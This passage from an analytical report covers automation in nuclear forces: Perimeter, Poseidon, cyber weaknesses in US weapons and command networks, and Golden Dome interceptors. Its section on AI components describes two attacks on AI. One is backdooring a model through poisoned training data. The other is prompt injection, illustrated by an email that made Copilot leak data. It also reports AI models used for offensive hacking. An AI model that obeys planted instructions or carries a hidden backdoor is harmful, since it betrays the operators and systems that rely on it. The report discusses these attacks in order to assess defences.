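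The case against Perimeter is that it adds another way for a war to start by accident, and that it is most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to activate it. The two arguments can be compared with a rough calculation. If a crisis has a 1% chance of producing a convincing false alarm, and Perimeter reduces the chance that leaders launch in response from 10% to 2%, it prevents a mistaken launch in one crisis in 1,250. It makes war less likely overall only if its own chance of causing a mistaken launch is lower than that. In the example of bombing that cuts cables and shakes the detectors, that chance was one in 10,000, so Perimeter would make war less likely. A smaller effect on the leaders or a higher fault rate would reverse the result, and nobody has good figures for either.

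Because Perimeter was secret, it could reassure Soviet leaders but not deter an enemy who didn't know about it. Podvig describes a Soviet idea to activate an automatic mode in a crisis and tell the other side. The announcement might have discouraged an attack on Moscow, but Washington could also have taken it as preparation for a Soviet attack.

### The proposal for an American version

Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's, but senior officers in several places would have judged whether they were met. The drawback is that each person with this authority could misuse it.

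In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a more automatic system for the United States in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an article for War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave a president too little time to respond before an attack disables the command system. They said the United States might therefore need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", which would detect an attack and direct the forces according to decisions made beforehand. They repeated their case in a later article.

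Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea within weeks. He said he strongly favoured using AI in the military, but nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are fairly optimistic about AI in other nuclear roles, wrote in 2021 that a human should always be in the loop for the use of nuclear weapons. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) add the usual technical objections, such as scarce training data and the risk of hacking.

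A more basic problem is that Lowther and McGiffin wanted a faster response, whereas the best argument for Perimeter is that it lets leaders delay one. A system that must respond before the command network is destroyed has to act on warning data, and almost every alarm from a warning system is false. The government could prepare for an attack that kills the president without automating the decision to launch, by giving more people launch authority in advance and improving the radio links to submarines, which would survive at sea.

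### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Perimeter was meant for retaliation, but a government could also use automation to make a threat more frightening. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away their steering wheel wins if the other driver sees this and can still swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether handing a nuclear decision to a computer has a similar effect.

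The researchers surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe.

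In one version of this explicit threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order.

In the first survey, making the threat explicit increased the share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line (from 35% to 56%) and reduced support for crossing it (from 54% to 45%). The table shows the additional effect of automating an explicit threat.

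| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | higher | no clear difference (0.6 points) |
| Support for crossing the line | lower | no clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | higher | no clear difference (1.6 points) |

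In the 2023 survey, 20% of respondents who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other threat. The 2023 version included a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence in 2024, and the effect on support was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. They did not think an automated threat was more likely to lead to nuclear use, yet fewer of them would defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or that backing down to a machine would be easier to justify to voters. Both are possible, but the difference of 9 percentage points among 117 MPs amounts to only about ten people. Schwartz and Horowitz later wrote in *Putting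 Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that the automated threats "were more credible", which is true for the two public samples but not for the MPs.

A survey can't show what a prime minister would do with real missiles on alert, and people in other countries may respond differently. The story also removed a major difficulty by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. In reality, Putin might announce a system that didn't exist, or keep a secret way to turn it off. He would have strong reason to turn it off once NATO had crossed the line, since launching would invite retaliation. The threat would be most convincing if nobody could stop the system, but that would also make a false alarm most dangerous.

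### What Russia has tested

On 29 October 2025, Putin announced that Russia had successfully tested Poseidon the day before. He said the vehicle had launched from its submarine using a booster motor and then run on its own reactor for some time. Three days earlier, he had announced a test of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia's chief of staff said it had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours. These announcements covered propulsion and endurance but gave little information about how either weapon navigates.

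Poseidon is about 20 metres long and two metres wide, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. The summary gives its speed as 60 to 70 knots, or 110 to 130 km/h. *La Armada rusa ya cuenta con un portador del sistema submarino Poseidón* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, claims a speed of more than 200 km/h and a diving depth of at least a kilometre. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so 200 km/h would take four to five times as much power as 120 km/h. The lower speed is easier to believe, though neither has independent confirmation.

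Putin said in July 2026 that the Poseidon project was in its final stage, Life.ru's *Путин* (2026) reported. The submarine *Khabarovsk* began sea trials that August. It can carry up to six Poseidons, according to Χατζημιχάλης's *Khabarovsk* (2026). Experts quoted by *Izvestia* expect the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030.

### Navigation and communication under water

Radio waves fade quickly in seawater. Their strength falls to 37% over about 250/√*f* metres, where *f* is the frequency in hertz. For satellite navigation signals, this distance is about 6 millimetres, so a submerged vehicle can't use them. For the very-low-frequency radio that navies use to reach submarines, at around 20,000 hertz, it is 1.8 metres, so a vessel can receive these signals only near the surface or, if it is deeper, through an antenna that floats up from it.

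Russia also has a transmitter operating at about 82 hertz, whose signal falls to about 37% of its strength with every 28 metres of seawater. A usable signal can reach a vehicle 100 metres down, but sending a few characters takes minutes. At a depth of a kilometre, the signal would have less than a millionth of a billionth of its original strength. Sound travels much farther under water, but a vehicle moving at 120 km/h would probably make too much noise to detect a distant signal.

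Without satellites, Poseidon presumably relies on inertial navigation, which works out its position from measured accelerations and rotations. Small errors build up. With an error of one nautical mile an hour, a 58-hour journey would end about 107 km off course. A good submarine system that drifts by only one nautical mile a day would be about 4.5 km off, which might be acceptable for a large warhead aimed at a coastal city. The vehicle could correct its position by using sonar to compare the seabed with a stored map, but sonar pulses would help an enemy find it.

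### Two days in which nobody may be able to call it back

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but it arrives far sooner. The table compares travel times over 7,000 km, roughly the distance from Russia's northern coast to the east coast of the United States.

| Weapon | Time to travel 7,000 km |
| --- | --- |
| Land-based ballistic missile | about half an hour |
| Burevestnik, at the average speed reported for its 2025 test | 7.5 hours |
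| Poseidon at 200 km/h | 35 hours |
| Poseidon at 110 to 130 km/h | 54 to 64 hours |
| Poseidon at 20 km/h, to make less noise | about 15 days |

In two days, the sides could agree on a ceasefire, or Russia could discover that it had launched because of a false alarm. Burevestnik flies through the air, so it could receive a recall order by radio if it has a suitable receiver. Poseidon would have to come up or trail an antenna to receive one, and Russia has not said whether Poseidon can do either.

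If Poseidon can be recalled, it also needs a default for when it receives no orders. If it stopped unless it received fresh orders, an enemy could defeat it by destroying the transmitters, which would make it useless for retaliation after a strike on Moscow. It would therefore have to keep going, and a missed recall would lead to a nuclear explosion. Suppose it checks for orders every six hours and has a 90% chance of receiving one each time. If a ceasefire came 24 hours into a 58-hour journey, five opportunities would remain. If failures were independent, the chance of missing all five would be one in 100,000. A 1% chance that the receiver is broken would raise that to about 1%.

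Poseidon would take two days to arrive, which makes it useless for a surprise attack on missile silos, so an American president who learned of a launch would not have to respond within minutes. The danger is greater if the vehicle waits in the ocean beforehand, because it could be much closer to its target and the United States might have only minutes or hours of warning. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert, told *Izvestia* that Poseidon could stay still at sea and set off when it received a signal, according to 凤凰网.

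### Loss, capture and choice of target

A waiting Poseidon would also leave a reactor and a nuclear warhead unguarded. A leak or a failed motor could strand both on the seabed, with no crew to repair or report the fault. An enemy that found the vehicle could try to take it, and with it the warhead design, the navigation software and perhaps the codes for authenticating orders. Deep water offers only limited protection. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine from almost 5 km down. Recovery can also be dangerous for the owner. American officials concluded that an explosion in northern Russia in August 2019, which killed at least five people, happened during the recovery of a Burevestnik from the sea.

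These problems apply to any nuclear weapon that travels for hours or days without a crew. North Korea says its Haeil underwater drone cruised for more than 59 hours in a March 2023 test, but it has published no more about recall than Russia has.

Nobody outside the programme seems to know how autonomous Poseidon is. It must at least steer, run its reactor and respond to faults without help, and rule-based software could do all of this. If its operators enter the coordinates of a port before launch, it does not select its own target and is no more an autonomous weapon than a ballistic missile is. Boltenkov also said that it could attack groups of enemy ships. Ships can move more than a thousand kilometres in two days, so Poseidon would need either updated coordinates or software that finds and identifies the ships at the end of its journey. With such software, it would be an autonomous weapon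 with a nuclear warhead, and it might have to tell an aircraft carrier from a large merchant ship by sonar. Russia has not announced any test of this ability.

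## Computer attacks on weapons and nuclear networks

An enemy who found a stranded Poseidon could study its software. Enemies can also reach a weapon's computers through a network, a supplier or an insider. American testers have broken into many U.S. weapons this way, often with basic tools. Much less is public about nuclear command networks, whose oldest equipment the United States is now replacing.

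### What testers did to American weapons

Late in a weapon system's development, the Pentagon's cybersecurity testers try to break in and take control as an enemy would, and they watch whether the operators notice and recover. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 for *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It found that nearly all the major weapons that went through operational testing in those years had mission-critical vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could keep the weapon from doing its job.

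In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. One team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several systems contained commercial software that still had its default password.

Programme offices already knew about some of the flaws. One office had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and blamed its contractor. Operators often missed the intrusions. One test team worked unnoticed for several weeks. On another system, the intrusion-detection software correctly flagged the testers, but operators had stopped paying attention to it because it always showed red.

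GAO did not name the weapons. Each of these examples comes from a single system, so they don't show how hard it was to break into a typical weapon. One system kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access to it. Developers may also have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service.

### Why programme offices discounted the results

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test. Officials at one agency could provide a list of the security controls they had installed, but no test results. Others objected that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would.

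Testers get this help, but they also work under limits that an enemy doesn't face. Most tests last a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Another team could not attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon relied on it. The test organisations and the National Security Agency told GAO that the extra access lets a team with little time imitate a more capable enemy.

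The testers seem to have the better argument. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of getting into a system in 41 hours. An equally skilled enemy who worked on it for 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's time, would have a 71% chance if each 41-hour stretch were an independent attempt. So a test in which nobody gets in is weak evidence that a system is secure.

### What has improved since 2018

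GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that by 2021 weapons programmes were running more cybersecurity tests during development and had better access to experts. But the contracts for three of the five programmes GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the military awarded them. The Pentagon warns programmes in its guidance, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it". GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps write guidance on cybersecurity requirements in contracts. The Army did so in 2022. In May 2026 the Navy expected to finish its guidance by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

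Test results may be improving as well. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) rated 6 of 12 systems survivable in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend, because even if the true rate were still 30%, six or more of the 12 would pass about 12% of the time. The rating also covers physical attacks, although cyber vulnerabilities were the main reason the other six systems fell short. In some tests, parts of the network were off limits.

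The office has had fewer people to look for such problems since the cuts of May 2025. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its staff say they now oversee more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this makes weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the country's land-based force. Five underground control centres shared a communications network with the missiles and took turns checking each one's condition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the checks fell out of sequence and jammed the network. One control centre apparently "didn't wait to take its turn", an Air Force spokesman told Cronk (2010) in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*.

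The crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem. The Air Force sent troops to inspect the sites, and they found no damage or sabotage, according to Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010). Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board in a control centre. Four days after the outage, engineers were still trying to reproduce the fault. "It could be the part, it could be the way that it was installed," the spokesman said in the Associated Press's *Air Force teams working to isolate missile glitch*.

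The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported that, according to officials, the missiles could not have launched by accident and the Air Force never lost the ability to launch them. An aircraft can take over from the underground crews. But the crews lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch attempt, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Loss of Control*. These accounts are compatible, because launching still required a valid order and codes even though one safeguard against misuse was missing for most of an hour.

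The outage, which was not an attack, led officials to look for weaknesses that an attacker could use. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2017 that President Obama had ordered an investigation afterwards, and that it found a flaw that could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems.

### Telling a fault from an intrusion

Nobody in Washington treated the outage as an emergency. Officials briefed the White House three days later, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*. In a crisis, the same blank displays could have looked like the start of an attack. The diagnosis took 45 minutes, which is longer than a missile's flight from Russia.

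Suppose equipment faults cause an outage of this size once every ten years. If the chance that an enemy causes one is 1 in 10 million on an ordinary day, about 0.04% of outages are attacks. If that chance rises to 1 in 1,000 a day during a crisis, 78% are. Officers would then have good reason to suspect an attack, but they would still be wrong about one time in five. These probabilities are invented, but the base rate matters here as much as it does in missile warning.

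A second outage elsewhere would make coincidence seem less likely, but it wouldn't rule out a fault. Voice of America reported that the same type of part had failed at two other missile sites. If many sites use the same part or install the same faulty update, several can fail together without enemy involvement.

Operators can also mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. In one of the tests GAO reviewed, the team imitated an attack by rebooting the weapon system, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Fixing ordinary faults therefore helps security by making attacks easier to notice.

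Operators also can't always trust the displays they would use to investigate. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. A second source of information that doesn't pass through the suspect equipment is very valuable, as it was during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* describes three ways a computer attack could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. An intruder could interfere with a command system and set off a chain of reactions, feed false signs of an attack into a warning system, or leave a country unsure whether it still controls its weapons. A mild version of the last problem occurred briefly at F.E. Warren Air Force Base without an intruder.

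### Replacing old equipment

The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 to 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until 2019, one NC3 system for sending nuclear orders used eight-inch floppy disks and a computer from the 1970s. It had no internet connection, and few outsiders knew how to program it.

Isolation gives useful but incomplete protection. Stuxnet reached computers that had no internet connection, probably on portable drives. Old equipment lacks modern encryption and activity logs, and it breaks down as spare parts and specialists become scarce. It may also lack error-checking, as did the equipment involved in the 1980 chip failure. New equipment can fix all of these problems, so modernisation can improve security in some ways even if it reduces it in others.

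Autonomy adds a lot of software to weapons, and each program may contain flaws that nobody has found. Officials quoted in HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* said that today's nuclear warheads contain little vulnerable computing because they are old, but that those due after 2030 may contain more.

Commercial equipment is cheaper and newer, but attackers can buy and study it. Sharing satellites with conventional forces also creates entanglement. In February 2022, an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network. Ukraine's military was using the network, but the attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. If a shared satellite system also carried nuclear orders, its owner would have to guess after an attack whether the intruder knew or cared about those orders.

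US law requires the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year. In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General opened a separate audit of what the department had done to reduce cybersecurity risks in high-risk NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026).

### Suppliers and their updates

A supply-chain attack targets the company that makes or updates a component instead of the military that uses it. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to network-management software made by SolarWinds, an American company. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers installed the update, but the intruders exploited far fewer of them.

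Customers normally check an update's digital signature to confirm that it comes from the supplier and that nobody has altered it on the way. The SolarWinds update had a valid signature because the intruders inserted their code before the company signed it. The Energy Department, which oversees nuclear warheads, found the malicious code on its business networks but said it had not reached systems essential to national security.

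Suppliers may also unknowingly install counterfeit chips, which the tests GAO reviewed in 2018 did not look for. DOT&E now recommends cyber assessments of supply chains and of the "software factories" where developers build and update military programs. NNSA, the agency that makes American warheads, has a strategy that covers both its production equipment and the computing in the weapons themselves (NNSA, 2026). The production equipment needs protection because an intruder in a factory could alter a part before anyone installs it.

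### What AI components add

Reviewers can check an update to ordinary software by reading the lines of code that changed. They can't check a retrained neural network for a backdoor this way, because its weights can't be read like code. A signature can confirm that the weights are the ones the supplier sent, but a model trained on poisoned data would still pass that check.

AI components may also need more frequent updates, because enemies change their equipment and tactics. Each update creates a route into the system that an intruder could use. An isolated radar computer that engineers update once a decade gives an intruder few opportunities, but if suppliers send it a new model every month, an intruder has 120 opportunities in the same period. The military can reduce this risk by carrying the files to the computer by hand and testing each model on a separate machine first, though this slows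 updates.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. A model receives both its operator's instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An enemy could hide an instruction in a document that an analyst asks the model to summarise, and the model might follow it. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but nobody has found a general solution to prompt injection.

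The damage depends heavily on what the model can do. If it can only write a summary, the worst result is a misleading summary, which is serious if it reaches a president. If it can also send messages or change files, the planted instruction may cause it to do so. A network that classifies radar tracks has no text input, so this attack doesn't apply to it.

### The Army's new command network

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an example of a military network built quickly by many suppliers. It gives soldiers and commanders in conventional forces a shared picture of the battlefield, and does not make nuclear decisions. Anduril, the lead contractor, had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

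On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a US Army technology official, wrote in a memo that Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system was "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting access without being detected. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance, and that the system kept no log of users' actions. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws awaiting assessment.

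Anduril replied that the memo was outdated and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, another contractor, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Chiulli's superior described the memo as part of a process for ranking and fixing problems. That is a fair defence of a prototype, since internal reviews are meant to find such problems before a war. But missing access controls and logs are basic omissions, similar to the ones testers found in weapons a decade earlier.

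By August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials said every application now goes through code scans and technical reviews. During a recent test, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether it was compromised. In a large exercise that summer, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

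Automatic quarantine would be harder to use in nuclear command, where the system must always work. If monitoring software wrongly cut off each of 40 applications once in 1,000 days, one of them would go down about every 25 days. At the same rate, the software would wrongly cut off one of the more than 200 systems in NC3 at least every five days. A backup could carry the orders in the meantime, but an enemy who learned what triggers the quarantine could try to trigger it.

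### AI that finds software flaws

AI systems have become very good at finding the flaws that all these attacks depend on. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, had teams build systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

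In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write working attacks, so Anthropic at first limited access to selected organisations that would use it for defence. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed at the time of the announcement.

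The UK's AI Security Institute gave the same model a simulated company network to break into. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies more to poorly guarded networks than to closely watched ones.

Attackers are already using AI models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The model did 80 to 90% of the work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also cites a September 2026 Anthropic report on attempts by governments and others to use advanced AI for cyber and military purposes.

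None of this shows that a model can break into a nuclear command system. Models have done best on software whose code they could read, and the code for NC3 is mostly secret. But modernisation brings in commercial parts that attackers can also obtain.

### Who gains when a fix takes months

Finding a flaw helps defenders only once they have fixed it. A browser maker can send out a fix within days, but a change to a nuclear system may need months of testing and certification. This caution is reasonable because a faulty update can itself disable computers. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

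Suppose attackers find any given flaw at an average rate of *a* per month and defenders at a rate of *d*, and a fix takes *P* months after the defenders find it. The chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix is in place is

1 − (*d* / (*a* + *d*)) × e^(−*aP*)

The fraction is the chance that the defenders find the flaw first, and the exponential is the chance that attackers then do not find it before the repair is finished. The figures in the table are illustrative.

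| Average time to find a flaw | Attackers find it before a one-week fix | Attackers find it before a six-month fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five years for both sides | 50% | 55% |
| Six months for both sides | 52% | 82% |
| Six months for defenders, five years for attackers | 9% | 18% |

If AI makes attackers and defenders ten times faster, owners who can fix a flaw in a week lose almost nothing, while those who need six months are much worse off. In the last row, defenders who have source code that attackers lack gain a lot from AI, even if their repairs are slow.

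For nuclear systems, then, the answer probably depends on the component. AI should favour defenders on secret, purpose-built software and attackers on commercial software. When a commercial supplier publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to learn where the flaw was, and AI makes this quicker. The nuclear version may stay exposed for months while engineers test the same fix. (Attackers still need a way to reach the system, which the table ignores.)

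The best time for defenders to find and fix flaws is before a system enters service, when nobody can attack it in use and repairs are easier. If each flaw takes an average of six months to find, a year of searching would find about 86% of them. Because the United States is replacing so much of its NC3 now, it could search many systems at once before they enter service.

Designers can also limit the damage a single flaw can cause. In a DARPA programme that ended in the 2010s, engineers rebuilt the software of an uncrewed Boeing helicopter around a small core they had mathematically proved correct. Professional hackers who already controlled one part of the computer could not break out of it to disrupt the flight. This work is slow, but AI has become much better at writing proofs, so it may soon be practical to verify more of the software this way.

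### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review independently examines whether a country's safeguards would prevent an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear launch. These safeguards include arming switches and the two-person rule, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

The United States completed its latest review in 2024, its first in more than 30 years, according to NTI. Congress had ordered it in the defence act for fiscal 2022. The Congressional Research Service says it covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the system that combines warning data to assess an attack. Congress wanted it to help prevent "cyber-related and other risks" that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons.

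In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new reviews, with AI included, in every country with nuclear weapons. It argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that AI weakens: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. It adds that the people who build the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

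The argument about testing is the strongest, because the limits on testing autonomous weapons apply here too. NTI helped persuade Congress to order the last review, so it is not a neutral judge of how useful reviews are. A review also can't force a military to fix anything, and one every 30 years would be of little use for software that changes this quickly.

Reviewers could still check several things that don't depend on a model's current version. They could list every AI component whose output can affect a nuclear decision, including components in conventional intelligence systems, and establish who can change each one. They could also check that crews can work from the original sensor data with the model switched off.

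Governments can do all this without signing a treaty or revealing their secrets to a rival. NTI has held workshops on such reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

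## Golden Dome and the decision to fire within seconds

A president warned of a nuclear attack has minutes to decide how to respond. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, includes weapons that might have to fire within about a minute of an enemy launch. President Trump ordered the shield on 27 January 2025 and asked for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept" (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). These interceptors would leave their orbits and crash into a missile while its motors were still burning.

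General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, wants to link existing sensors and weapons by 2028 to defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue" state, and to add newer technology by 2035. He described these plans in September 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system meeting all the aims of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

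### Finding the warhead and choosing the interceptor

The motors of a long-range missile burn for three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). During this boost phase, the missile is bright and easy to detect. It then releases its warhead, often with decoys, and they coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Space has no air to slow the lighter objects, so a balloon decoy and a warhead follow the same path. If sensors can't tell one warhead from nine decoys, the defence has to fire at all ten. In the last minute of flight, the atmosphere slows light decoys and exposes the warhead, but only interceptors near the missile's target can reach it.

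The existing American defence against long-range missiles uses interceptors in Alaska and California that are meant to hit warheads while they coast. The American Physical Society judged that US systems had little ability to stop even North Korean missiles and that this would probably remain true for 15 years.

Space-based interceptors would strike before the missile released any decoys. To do so they must be close to the launch site, but a satellite in a low orbit is over any one site only briefly. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) analysed constellations of 2,000 interceptors and found that, in the more efficient arrangement, only one to three could reach a given missile in time. Software has to match those few to their targets without wasting any. An enemy can make this harder by launching many missiles together, or by adding cheap rockets without warheads that the defence can't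 distinguish from real missiles in time.

### A time budget for the boost phase

The table uses Wright's estimates for a solid-fuel missile with a range of 10,000 km.

| Seconds after launch | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | Warning satellites can reliably detect the missile |
| 45 | Software can first calculate where to send an interceptor |
| 75 | The interceptor fires, if people have had 30 seconds to decide |
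| 175 | Last moment at which a hit keeps the warhead from reaching its target |
| 180 | The motors burn out |
| 190 to 200 | The missile may have released its warhead and decoys |

An interceptor fired at 45 seconds has 130 seconds to reach the missile. Waiting for a human decision leaves only 100 seconds, so the interceptor must fly faster and carry more fuel, including fuel to accelerate the extra fuel. In Wright's figures, each additional kilometre per second multiplies the interceptor's mass by about 1.6. The next table gives the mass of each satellite, including its interceptor.

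| Missile and arrangement of the 2,000 satellites | Fires without waiting | Waits 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solid fuel, burns for three minutes; satellites evenly spaced | 855 kg | 2,490 kg |
| Solid fuel, burns for three minutes; satellites in groups of five | 19,900 kg | cannot arrive in time |
| Liquid fuel, burns for five minutes; satellites in groups of five | 780 kg | 1,030 kg |

With evenly spaced satellites, allowing 30 seconds for a decision adds about 3,300 tonnes to the mass in orbit. Against an older liquid-fuel missile, the same delay adds only about a third to each satellite's mass, which might be acceptable. Pentagon studies have found that an enemy could build missiles that burn out in under a minute. The defence would then have at most ten seconds between calculating its aim and the last moment when a hit would be useful, which is too little time even for a fully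 automated system.

The American Physical Society likewise concludes that interceptors would have to fire "almost automatically". It says machine learning might speed up tracking, but nobody has quantified the improvement. Booz Allen, a contractor that proposed one such system, suggested AI would let interceptors fire very early. Wright doubts that firing so early would help. Forty-five seconds after launch, the defence has little idea where the missile is going, and an interceptor sent to the wrong place needs extra fuel to correct its course. By 75 seconds the missile has travelled about 70 km and used up its first stage, so its type and direction are much clearer. Waiting may therefore be worthwhile even if nobody uses the time to decide whether to fire.

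A person probably couldn't add much in those 30 seconds, because they would see the same track as the software, from the same sensors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the same problem, even with about a minute. Realistically, people have to decide before the launch whether the software may fire by itself, at what kinds of target and over which countries. While warheads are coasting, a person has enough time to approve individual shots, at least in a small attack.

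### Guetlein's plan for more automation

On 14 September 2026, Guetlein said that in peacetime the command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop". As the threat accelerates, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation." Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, quote him in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026) and point out that he did not explain who decides that the threat has accelerated, or which shots the software would then refuse to take. They also ask what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the change.

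The plan would also struggle with the surprise attack that Guetlein wants to stop first, because the system would still be in its peacetime setting when the attack began. If engineers build the 855 kg satellites to save weight and the military then requires a 30-second human decision in peacetime, each satellite could protect only about half its intended area against a solid-fuel missile. Heavier satellites would avoid this problem but lose the weight saving. The problem is smaller for the 2028 stage, which relies on existing weapons, including interceptors that have more time.

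Golden Dome would be most automated during a crisis, when Russia or China would be most likely to mistake an accidental shot for the start of a war.

Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them, as Israel does for its air-raid warnings, which can go out within seconds without a human decision. Israel has refined those rules over thousands of real launches. But a mistaken shot could destroy another country's rocket, which is more serious than sending people to shelters for a false alarm.

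Directive 3000.09 provides part of the missing procedure. Its exemption for supervised defences doesn't seem to cover orbital interceptors that protect a whole country, so they would need senior review unless the pending revision changes this.

### What the 2026 tests covered

The programme had held two large tests by August 2026, one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over longer distances than in any earlier test, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The tests are useful evidence that data can get from a sensor to a weapon, but the public account does not cover how well the software distinguished targets or how decisions were divided between the software and people.

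Twelve contractors passed ground tests of data transfer and propulsion for space-based interceptors. Flight tests begin in 2027. According to Arms Control Today, an interceptor has to reach a designated point in space to pass the next stage, which is much easier than hitting an accelerating missile that may change course.

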